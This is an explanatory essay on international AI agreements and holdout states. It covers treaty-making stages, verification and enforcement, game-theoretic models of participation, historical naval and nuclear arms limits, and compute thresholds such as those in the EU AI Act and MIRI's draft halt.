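# Verification, Enforcement and Holdout States in International AI Agreements

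## What these agreements promise, and what a holdout is

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments accept common rules for developing or using the technology. Some of the rules under discussion cover particular uses, such as weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Others would limit development itself, for instance by capping the computing power a developer may use to train one model. The nearest precedent for limits on development is arms control, where each state also gives up something it values on condition that its rivals do the same, and each has reason to suspect that they will not.

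That condition gives some states far more weight than others. The United States and China host most of the companies at the frontier of AI, so if either rejected a cap on training, much of that training would remain uncapped. If a country with no AI developers and no chip factories refused, little would change. A *holdout* is a state whose participation matters to an agreement and which refuses the agreement or one of its central terms. Which states qualify depends on what the agreement covers. The Netherlands trains few frontier models, but ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is based there, so any scheme for tracking chips from the factory onwards would be incomplete if the Dutch refused to join.

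### From a negotiated text to a binding treaty

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the usual stages of making one. Delegations negotiate the text, normally under a mandate that fixes what they may draft, and then adopt it, which settles the wording. Adoption at an international conference requires a two-thirds vote by default, but many disarmament bodies use a consensus rule instead, so a proposal fails if any participating state formally objects.

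After a treaty is adopted, governments sign it. For most multilateral treaties, signing does not yet oblige a state to carry out the terms, but the state must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after a vote at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. The treaty usually enters into force once a stated number or list of states has ratified it, and from then on it binds only its parties.

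A reluctant government can resist at each of these stages. It can keep a subject out of the mandate, object at adoption, sign but never ratify, or ratify while excluding a clause it dislikes.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024) shows how slowly the stages can follow one another. The organisation adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (Center for AI and Digital Policy [CAIDP], 2024). The convention opened for signature in Vilnius that September, and the United States and the European Union signed on the first day. The Commission did not propose that the EU "conclude", or ratify, the convention until June 2025 (European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The convention enters into force about three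 months after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

A political declaration requires little of this. Governments or their leaders endorse a statement of intent, which takes effect as soon as they publish it, and a government that later ignores it breaks no law. Declarations are quick to produce and can attract governments that would not ratify the same text as a treaty.

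Important states still decline to join them. In November 2023, 45 countries joined a US-led declaration with ten measures on the responsible military use of AI, but China stayed out, the South China Morning Post reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. Sam Bresnick, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the newspaper that Beijing probably supported many of the proposals but had little enthusiasm for joining an American effort. Earlier that month, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British-hosted summit on AI safety. If Bresnick is right, China objected more to the sponsor than to the content, and softer wording would not have helped.

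### The four working parts

An agreement meant to restrain its parties needs a *limit*, which bans an activity or restricts how much of it they may do. A numerical limit is a ceiling, ratio or threshold for a quantity such as the number of warheads, the tonnage of warships or the amount of computation.

It also needs *verification*, the collection and assessment of evidence that parties are keeping their commitments. The evidence comes from national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools), the parties' declarations, and inspectors. The most intrusive form of verification is the challenge inspection, which one party requests at short notice because it suspects another of a violation.

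Evidence alone rarely settles matters, because parties will disagree about what a clause means or whether an odd instrument reading amounts to a breach. *Dispute resolution* is the procedure for deciding such questions. It is compulsory when one party can start it and obtain a binding decision without the other's further consent. *Enforcement* is what follows a breach: sanctions, loss of benefits, or release of the other parties from their own obligations.

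The parts of an agreement depend on one another. Inspectors cannot check a limit that nobody has defined, and a tribunal has little to judge without evidence. A government may still accept one part and reject another. For example, it may accept a limit but refuse to let foreign inspectors into the buildings where they would check it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient worked example because it contains a complete draft agreement with commentary. Under this proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, governments would halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that may take decades.

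They set their limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that make up a training run. They would prohibit any run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need official approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

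Member governments would check compliance by locating existing AI chips and tracking new ones. Their methods would include supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Nobody could keep a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing executive council. Reluctant states would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could face economic sanctions if they still refused to join.

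This agreement would have great *depth*, meaning that it would require states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, was already over the proposed ceiling when they wrote.

The draft is an advocacy proposal and has no official standing. Its authors concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. They also list its drawbacks: lost benefits from more capable AI, the surrender of the American lead, the risk that secrets leak through inspections, losses for industry and financial markets, and some new opportunities for authoritarian power.

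Many governments and experts reject the premise that only a halt is acceptable. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to the Voice of America report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms humans at every task. Most respondents to the question therefore gave a lower figure, and someone who fears such an outcome may still prefer regulation to a ban.

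### Five kinds of difficult state

India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), so its nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998 did not violate the treaty. Other governments could protest and impose sanctions, but they could not cite a breach of the NPT.

A state can also join a treaty but refuse a term by making a reservation, a declaration on joining that excludes or changes a provision's effect for that state. The United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988 with a reservation that requires its specific consent in each case before a dispute involving it can go to the International Court of Justice under the convention. The convention's ban on genocide still binds the United States.

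Blocking adoption does wider damage, because it also denies the text to states that want it. More than 100 states had asked for new law on autonomous weapons. In Geneva in November 2026, Russia led the opposition to a mandate for negotiating a binding treaty, in a forum that works by consensus, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*.

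North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A state that withdraws has often used its years of membership to gain technology or time, while the other parties made plans that relied on its promise.

A state can also join an agreement and then cheat. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but kept running a large secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who might have found it.

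A cheat is not strictly a holdout, because it accepts every term on paper, and the two need different remedies. Better inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, but they could not have brought India into the NPT. A right to opt out of one clause can win over a state that objects only to that clause, but not one that objects to the whole agreement. Majority voting removes a blocker's veto but does not oblige the blocker to join. Governments also move between these positions. For example, inspectors had found North Korea in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations a decade before it left the NPT.

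### AI agreements and proposals in December 2026

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among the main intergovernmental texts on AI, and it does not target frontier development. It excludes national defence matters, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A cap on training would have to cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, but Article 3 also excludes that work unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

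The talks on autonomous weapons have produced only a mandate. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and left its legal nature open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

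The United States and China have dealt with each other on AI mostly through announcements. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

The governments then agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also planned a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

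After the leaders met again in November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further understanding on military AI, but it appears in no written statement and its scope is uncertain. In the interview covered by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he spoke at one point of human involvement in "any military decisions" and at another only of "major military actions". Without a written text that specifies the scope, neither government can show that the other has violated the understanding.

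The last two agreements on the list are political declarations. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union call for testing, shared incident reports and a possible UN institution. Ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Its text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers protecting AI supply chains and expresses a shared vision of AI-led growth, which is close to the opposite of MIRI's aim.

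In December 2026 the main instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | Legal status | Numerical limit | Verification | Binding dispute resolution | Absent major powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Treaty; binds only states that ratify it, once in force | None | Parties' own reports to a follow-up conference; no inspections | None; parties negotiate or choose another peaceful means | China, Russia and India took no part in the negotiations |
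| Autonomous-weapons mandate (November 2026) | Decision to develop an instrument; legal nature open | None yet | None yet | None yet | None absent; Russia and the United States opposed a binding treaty |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Political arrangement | None announced | None announced; the channel is for warnings | None announced | All except the two |
| US-China "joint guardrails" and military understanding (November 2026) | Spoken announcements | None announced | None announced | None announced | All except the two |
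| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Political declaration | None; mentions "capability thresholds" without defining them | None; proposes exploring an institution that could enable it | None | At launch: United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India, Japan |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Political declaration | None | None | None | At signing: China, Russia and every EU member |
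| US-led declaration on military AI (2023) | Political declaration | None | None | None | China, Russia |

No government has yet had to decide, under any of these instruments, whether to accept a ceiling on AI development, a foreign inspector in a data centre or a binding ruling. The refusals so far have been over legal form, as in Geneva, or perhaps over sponsorship, as with the 2023 declaration. They are weak evidence of how a major power would respond to terms as demanding as MIRI's. Older treaties are better evidence, because their parties did have to decide on ceilings, inspectors and courts.

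## How one refusal changes what the other states will accept

The stricter an agreement's terms, the more reason a reluctant government has to stay outside. Drafters can therefore weaken the terms until every important state joins, or keep them strict and lose some of those states. When a state refuses, governments that were willing to join must decide whether the terms are still worth accepting, which depends on what the holdout does while they restrain themselves.

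Economists have studied a government's decision to join a treaty mostly in the case of pollution. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In the model, a government joins and stays only if membership leaves it better off.

### Ten states and a shared benefit

In an invented example, much simpler than Barrett's equations, ten identical states each decide whether to restrain themselves. A state that does so loses 10 but gives all ten states, including itself, a benefit of 3 each. A state acting alone would lose 10 to gain 3, so none does. If all ten restrained themselves, each would gain 30 and lose 10, leaving it 20 better off.

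In an agreement with k members, each member receives 3k and loses 10, so the agreement benefits its members once 3k is at least 10. Three members would each be worse off by 1 and would do better to abandon the agreement. Four members would each come out ahead by 2, while the six outsiders would contribute nothing and gain 12 each.

An agreement among four states is stable. If one member left, the other three would stop restraining themselves, and the leaver's gain would fall from 2 to 0. If a fifth state joined, its gain would fall from 12 to 5. An agreement of five would not last, because any member could raise its gain from 5 to 12 by leaving, knowing that the other four would still find restraint worthwhile. Members of any larger agreement would also have an incentive to leave. The ten states therefore end up with a combined gain of 80, instead of the 200 that full participation would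 give them.

In this model, agreements with wide membership achieve little, as two changes to the numbers show. If restraint cost only 2, each state would restrain itself without a treaty, because its own benefit of 3 exceeds the cost. All ten could sign, but the agreement would have no depth. If restraint instead cost 10 and gave each state a benefit of only 1.1, the agreement would need all ten members to be worthwhile. Nobody would leave, because one departure would end it, but each state would gain just 1.

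Barrett also modelled states that deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a cheater by suspending their own restraint. Suspension hurts the punishers too, so he counted only threats that they would not later prefer to bargain away. He found in both models that when many countries share the resource, agreements achieve little more than countries would without cooperating.

Osmani and Tol point out that this kind of model cannot explain agreements with high membership, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The protocol probably attracted so many members partly because it restricted trade with non-parties, which made staying outside costly.

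### When the outsider is a rival

The outsiders in this example contribute nothing, but they do not harm the members. In an arms race, a state that keeps building also makes its restrained rivals less safe. A loss L represents this harm and falls on every restrained state as long as at least one capable rival stays outside. A member of an incomplete agreement then gains 3k − 10 − L. If all ten join, the loss disappears.

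| States restraining themselves | Each outsider's gain | Each member's gain, no rivalry | Each member's gain, L = 4 | Each member's gain, L = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | −1 | −5 | −26 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | −2 | −23 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 1 | −20 |
| 9 | 27 | 17 | 13 | −8 |
| 10 | no outsiders | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With L = 4, the smallest workable agreement has five members instead of four. A refusal is unwelcome, but the other states can still form an agreement. With L = 25, even nine members would each lose 8, so an agreement needs all ten states and any one of them can veto it. The threshold for this veto is L = 17, where nine members exactly break even.

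A *free rider* benefits from other states' restraint without contributing, while a *competitor* uses that restraint to get ahead. If one of the ten states refuses and the other nine go ahead, each of the nine loses 3 if the holdout is a free rider. If it is a competitor and L = 25, each loses 20 because the agreement collapses.

A high L also makes a complete agreement more stable, because a member that left would cause the other nine to give up, and its own gain would fall from 20 to zero. The difficulty is in recruiting the last state. This stability does assume, however, that the others notice a departure at once. A state that could secretly build a decisive lead would still be tempted to leave, so verification matters more against competitors than against free riders.

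### Which AI risks fit which case

The main problem with sharing AI incident reports is free riding. A government could learn from other countries' reports without filing its own, but those countries would not fall far behind by filing theirs. Much the same is true of publishing AI safety research. A few willing states can therefore begin either without waiting for the rest.

A ceiling on training is closer to the competitor case. Companies in the restrained countries could lose customers to firms that kept training larger models, and their armed forces might face an opponent with better software. The size of the loss depends on the agreement's terms and on which state stays outside. A delay of a few weeks for safety tests might resemble L = 4. MIRI's proposed halt, which could last decades, might resemble L = 25 if China or the United States stayed outside. If the outsider had no advanced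 chips, members might lose almost nothing.

Other risks depend on the least careful state. If any one developer could release a model that helps terrorists make a dangerous pathogen, nine states would get little protection from being careful while a tenth was careless. Every state with such a developer would be essential, even without any rivalry, because the states would benefit only if all of them took part.

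Governments may also disagree about which case they are in. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence and keep control of it will consider L enormous. One that expects any developer to lose control will consider no lead worth having, and may want to stop even if others continue. Because this disagreement is partly about facts, evidence about the technology might change a refusal that better treaty terms could not.

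By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Its place on the agenda is weak evidence of how either leader weighs those risks against falling behind the other country.

### Unequal states and hidden payoffs

The ten states in the example are identical, know one another's payoffs and cannot pay one another. Real governments differ from them in all three respects, so the outcome can depend more on which states join than on how many do.

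Payments could make possible some agreements that the model rules out. If L is still 25 but one state values each act of restraint at 0.5 instead of 3, full participation would bring that state 5 and cost it 10. It therefore refuses, and the other nine each forgo a gain of 20. The nine could persuade it to join with a combined payment worth slightly more than 5, in money, technology or a security guarantee, and still be far better off than without an agreement.

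The other states do not know how little the reluctant state needs. Together they would give as much as 180 to save the agreement, so the reluctant state has reason to exaggerate its objections and the others have reason to doubt them. At first, a government that cannot accept the terms behaves much like one that is waiting for a better offer.

### Why a lasting agreement is harder to negotiate

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, examined this waiting contest. In the first stage of his two-stage model, two states bargain over two possible deals. Both would prefer either deal to none, but each favours a different one. Each waits for the other to give way, and both are worse off until they agree.

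Once one state concedes, both states must enforce the chosen deal. Each would gain briefly by cheating while the other complied, but the threat of lasting retaliation can deter them. The threat works best when states care about the future and detect violations quickly. It works less well when the deal is lopsided, because the state with the worse terms has less to lose if cooperation ends.

Earlier theorists had stressed that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon's model shows that the same expectation can delay the initial deal. The longer an agreement will last, the more a state gains from slightly better terms, and the less another year of waiting matters by comparison. If neither side gives way at once, the expected delay is:

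(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x is what the first state gains each year from the deal it prefers, and y is what it gains each year from the other deal. c₁ and c₂ are what the two states each lose per year without an agreement, and r is the yearly rate at which they discount the future. In one of Fearon's examples, x is 1, y is 0, c₁ and c₂ are both 5, and r is 10%, so the expected delay is one year. If r were 5%, the expected delay would be two years.

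Enforcement has to be possible before this contest begins. Fearon argues that if states expect every deal to break down, they will discuss how to make monitoring feasible, sign vague agreements or not negotiate at all. The AI declarations described above fit that prediction, although a lack of interest would also explain them. Once states can make a binding deal, its terms are worth fighting over. Better tools for checking compliance with AI limits could therefore make negotiations tougher.

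Fearon's evidence includes the Kennedy Round of trade talks, in which governments made the decisive concessions in 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. He also reinterprets the early nuclear arms race, when American officials said in the 1950s that they could not verify disarmament without inspectors, whom the Soviet Union refused to admit. But Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this advantage "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon interprets this as Dulles holding out for better terms.

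The memo is also consistent with the view of Matthew Evangelista, the historian of these talks whom Fearon cites, that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. Fearon calls his own evidence preliminary. His result also depends on there being only two possible deals. He acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear prediction when negotiators can divide the gains in many ways.

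In talks among many states, a stubborn government has an added reason to settle, because the others may go ahead without it. When Britain held up negotiations on the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area. Such a threat works when the members can keep the benefits to themselves. In the ten-state example, it would fail against a free rider, which gains 12 outside the agreement and only 5 by joining. It would also fail against a competitor with L = 25, because the others have no worthwhile agreement to make without that competitor.

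As Tingley notes, a state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, and the more its rival cares about the future, the more reason the rival has to choose a damaging conflict now. The threat of retaliation may not deter the rising state, which may later be too strong to punish. A government that trails in AI could therefore reject an agreement that benefits both sides today if it expects the leader to use its share of the benefits to extend the lead.

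### What a good compliance record proves

States seem to honor their agreements most of the time. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom set out to break a treaty, and that most apparent breaches come from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity or the time it takes to carry out large social and economic changes. If this is right, drafters of an AI treaty might leave out punishments that frighten off a holdout.

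Their examples come largely from arms control and the environment. Every year the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating arms treaties, but in their view only one charge, about a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, was beyond reasonable dispute. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions binds governments, although power companies and drivers cause the pollution. Even a willing government may lack the officials, money or expertise to control them. A cap on AI training would raise the same difficulty, because private companies do most of the training.

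Chayes and Chayes also cite Robert Keohane, a political scientist who surveyed two centuries of American foreign policy. He found only 40 theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. Chayes and Chayes concede, however, that nobody can measure the general level of compliance. They treat the claim that states tend to comply as a working assumption and support it with examples.

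Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but argue that this may only show that the treaties demanded little. Governments choose which treaties to make, and they usually avoid those they expect to break. Similarly, a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals can still avoid mistakes by playing easier pieces.

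The paper illustrates the argument with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. As the agreed tariff cut deepens, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of a retaliatory tariff lasting two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Their historical evidence supports the same conclusion. The American-Soviet SALT II treaty of 1979 let the two sides' nuclear arsenals grow by 50–70%. Most cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, by contrast, governments deepened their commitments in the 1990s and strengthened enforcement at the same time by making it harder for an offender to block retaliation.

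Oil tankers provide a useful test because the rules changed. Under an early treaty, tankers discharged at least three times the legal limit of oil at sea, and sometimes far more. From 1978, governments required separate ballast tanks, which are easier to check than discharges. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers complied with the equipment rule. Since monitoring and penalties improved together, the case supports using both, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

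Some deep agreements are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, eliminated a class of weapons but had no provisions for punishing a breach. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system behind this and later arms cuts no longer exists, so its earlier behaviour is a poor baseline for measuring depth. This reply is weaker for the missile treaty, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

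Their warning about compliance rates is more convincing than the claim that deep agreements generally need punishment. Chayes and Chayes partly anticipate this warning, observing that essential parties may reject strict rules if they doubt that others will comply, and that negotiators may then settle for looser ones. Perfect compliance with a vague AI declaration would therefore be poor evidence of how governments would behave under a training ceiling.

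Downs and colleagues consider excluding states that would often need to break the rules. The remaining members could then make and enforce deeper commitments, perhaps admitting others gradually. On whether governments must choose between a deep agreement and a broad one, they write, "We do not know." Excluding a state is not an option if it is a strong enough competitor, because the states that restrain themselves would be worse off than with no agreement at all.

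## Numerical limits and how they are adjusted

When a strong competitor stays outside an agreement, drafters can still include a limit that loosens if the competitor keeps building. Governments tried this with battleships in the 1930s, and their experience shows that the choice of number matters a great deal.

Numerical limits reduce some arguments over wording. Governments can dispute for years whether a fleet is excessive, but they can quickly settle whether it has 15 battleships or 20. The limit has to apply to something that matters and that outsiders can count, and it has to stay meaningful as technology changes.

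A numerical limit should be both accurate and verifiable, but these demands can conflict. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many. Neither side normally keeps its bombers loaded, so inspectors could count the aircraft but would have found no warheads on them. The negotiators accepted an inaccurate count because both sides could check it.

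### The Washington ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits on the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that its five parties could have. Under the text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the United States and the British Empire were each allowed 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each, which gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches in calibre.

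The treaty also named the ships that each navy could keep, so a naval attaché could check the list against the ships in harbour. A ship's weight was harder to judge by eye. Italy declared its Littorio-class battleships at 35,000 tons, although they displaced more than 40,000.

The negotiators left a bigger gap by limiting each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns without limiting the number of cruisers. The navies began competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to cap their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. France and Italy did not join that part of the treaty.

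Japan's government came to regard its ratio as intolerable. In a statement preserved by Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, it said the "inferior ratio" damaged national prestige and caused permanent discontent. It called for "an agreed, common upper limit", set as low as possible, and for offensive weapons to be abolished or drastically reduced.

The ratio made Japan look weaker than it was in its own waters. The United States had two oceans to defend and Britain had a worldwide empire, while Japan could keep its fleet together. The treaty also barred the Americans and the British from building new bases on most of their western Pacific islands. For much of the period, Congress did not fund a fleet as large as the treaty allowed. An equal ceiling would have removed the insult, but it would have let Japan outbuild its rivals in the region, so they would not accept it.

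In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Tokyo wanted to end the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly. None of the powers agreed. Secretary of State Hull (1934) expressed regret in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. The Washington limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

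The five powers met again at a conference in London that opened on 9 December 1935. Japan's delegation walked out in January, after the others rejected a common upper limit.

### The escalator clauses of 1930 and 1936

Article 21 of the 1930 treaty, also in Papers Past, already let a party raise its own tonnage if it believed that new construction by a navy outside the treaty materially affected its security. It first had to tell the other parties how much it would add and why. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship.

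This is an *escalator clause*, which lets parties exceed a limit if another state, often a non-party, builds beyond it. Britain could accept a ceiling without fearing that France or Italy would overtake it. In the ten-state example above, such a clause reduces L, the loss that members suffer when a rival stays outside, because members can exceed the limit in response. The clause can also spread an arms race. If Britain had added cruisers in response to France, the United States and Japan could have added cruisers too, even if France worried neither of them.

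After Japan left, the United States, Britain and France abandoned ratios and limits on total tonnage. Their treaty of March 1936, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited only the size and guns of individual ships, and required each party to announce its building plans in advance. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for capital ships and lowered their maximum gun calibre to 14 inches. But the gun limit would return to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937.

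Britain prepared a last appeal to Tokyo. According to an American telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the British ambassador was to ask Japan to accept the 14-inch limit and to do nothing that might lead others to invoke the escalator clause "and so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground".

Japan refused the 14-inch limit, and it went back to 16 inches. The United States redesigned its North Carolina class to carry 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships and kept them, so acting early on the stricter limit left it with smaller guns than the new limit allowed.

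Article 25 of the 1936 treaty contained a broader escalator clause. If a non-party authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the treaty's limits, any party could depart from those limits as far as its security required. That party first had to state exactly what it planned and why, consult the other parties on keeping the departure small, and wait three months.

Using the clause required evidence about Japan, which had rejected proposals to exchange information on naval construction. In a 1938 telegram published by the Office of the Historian, American officials conceded that they had "no completely convincing evidence" that any country outside the treaty had exceeded the limits. They based their case on Japan's refusal to supply information, and they wanted to invoke the clause without setting a new upper limit.

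That spring, Britain and the United States announced that they would depart from the limits. France said it would respect 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that figure, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. Japanese naval circles answered that a country with an inferior navy needed secrecy, and that Japan would have to build larger ships if its rivals did. On 30 June the three parties signed a protocol on escalation and settled on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Navy General Board, a naval history site, distinguishes this change from the automatic reversion of the gun limit.

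The suspicion was correct. Japan had started building the battleship *Yamato* the previous November. It displaced more than 60,000 tons, far above even the raised limit, and carried 18.1-inch guns.

The escalator clause helped the remaining parties keep some limit, although the Americans had wanted none. But war ended the arrangement 14 months later, so nobody knows whether the 45,000-ton limit would have lasted. The clause also depended on information about Japan, the one naval power that had no duty to provide any.

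### New START and China's absence

Equal ceilings avoid the insult of a ratio that gives one state less, but they suit states that are already roughly equal, as the United States and Russia were when they signed New START in 2010. Each could deploy up to 1,550 nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). A third ceiling limited each to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

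The treaty weakened well before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the ceilings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The parties had used the treaty's only permitted extension in 2021, so they needed a new arrangement to keep limits in place after 5 February 2026.

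Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired. For the first time in more than half a century, no binding limit covered the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was now impossible without China "because of their vast and rapidly growing stockpile".

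China's stockpile had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times. China rejects a three-way limit with the United States and Russia, pointing out that its arsenal is still much smaller than theirs. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) examines this dispute.

Both sides would have trouble finding a number. If all three states accepted a ceiling of 1,550, China could more than double its arsenal without breaking it. If they set the ceiling at 600, the United States and Russia would have to cut their deployed warheads by about 60%. A ratio based on present arsenals would avoid both problems, but it would give China the kind of formal inferiority that Japan rejected in 1934. (The comparison is rough, because the figure for China covers its whole stockpile and New START counted only deployed warheads.)

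New START also had no escalator clause. With one, the United States might have kept a ceiling on Russia while adding warheads in response to China. It would still have had to persuade Russia to readmit inspectors, and Russia could have claimed a matching increase.

Negotiations had not begun by December 2026. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that morning that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if it halted its build-up. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission may be a sign that China's position is shifting, but it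 is weak evidence of a new policy.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, blames Trump for letting the treaty lapse. In the editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he proposes that Britain, France and the three countries freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor treaty. A freeze is quick to agree on because it needs no new numerical limit, but it would temporarily preserve the present inequality between their forces.

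### A number that triggers duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of models above a training compute threshold but does not ban those models. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

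The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a smaller model that it considers equally capable, and it can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Errors in the threshold are therefore fairly easy to correct. If it is too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, and if it is too high, the Commission can still regulate a dangerous model that falls below it.

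A ban leaves less room for error. The main ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, is a tenth of the European threshold, so the draft would ban any training run large enough to trigger the European presumption. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far more harmful than setting it too low.

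Besides the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP threshold for approval and monitoring, they propose a ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training of existing models. By their count, 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published many of these openly, so governments could not recall them but might prevent anyone from greatly improving them.

### How long a forbidden training run takes

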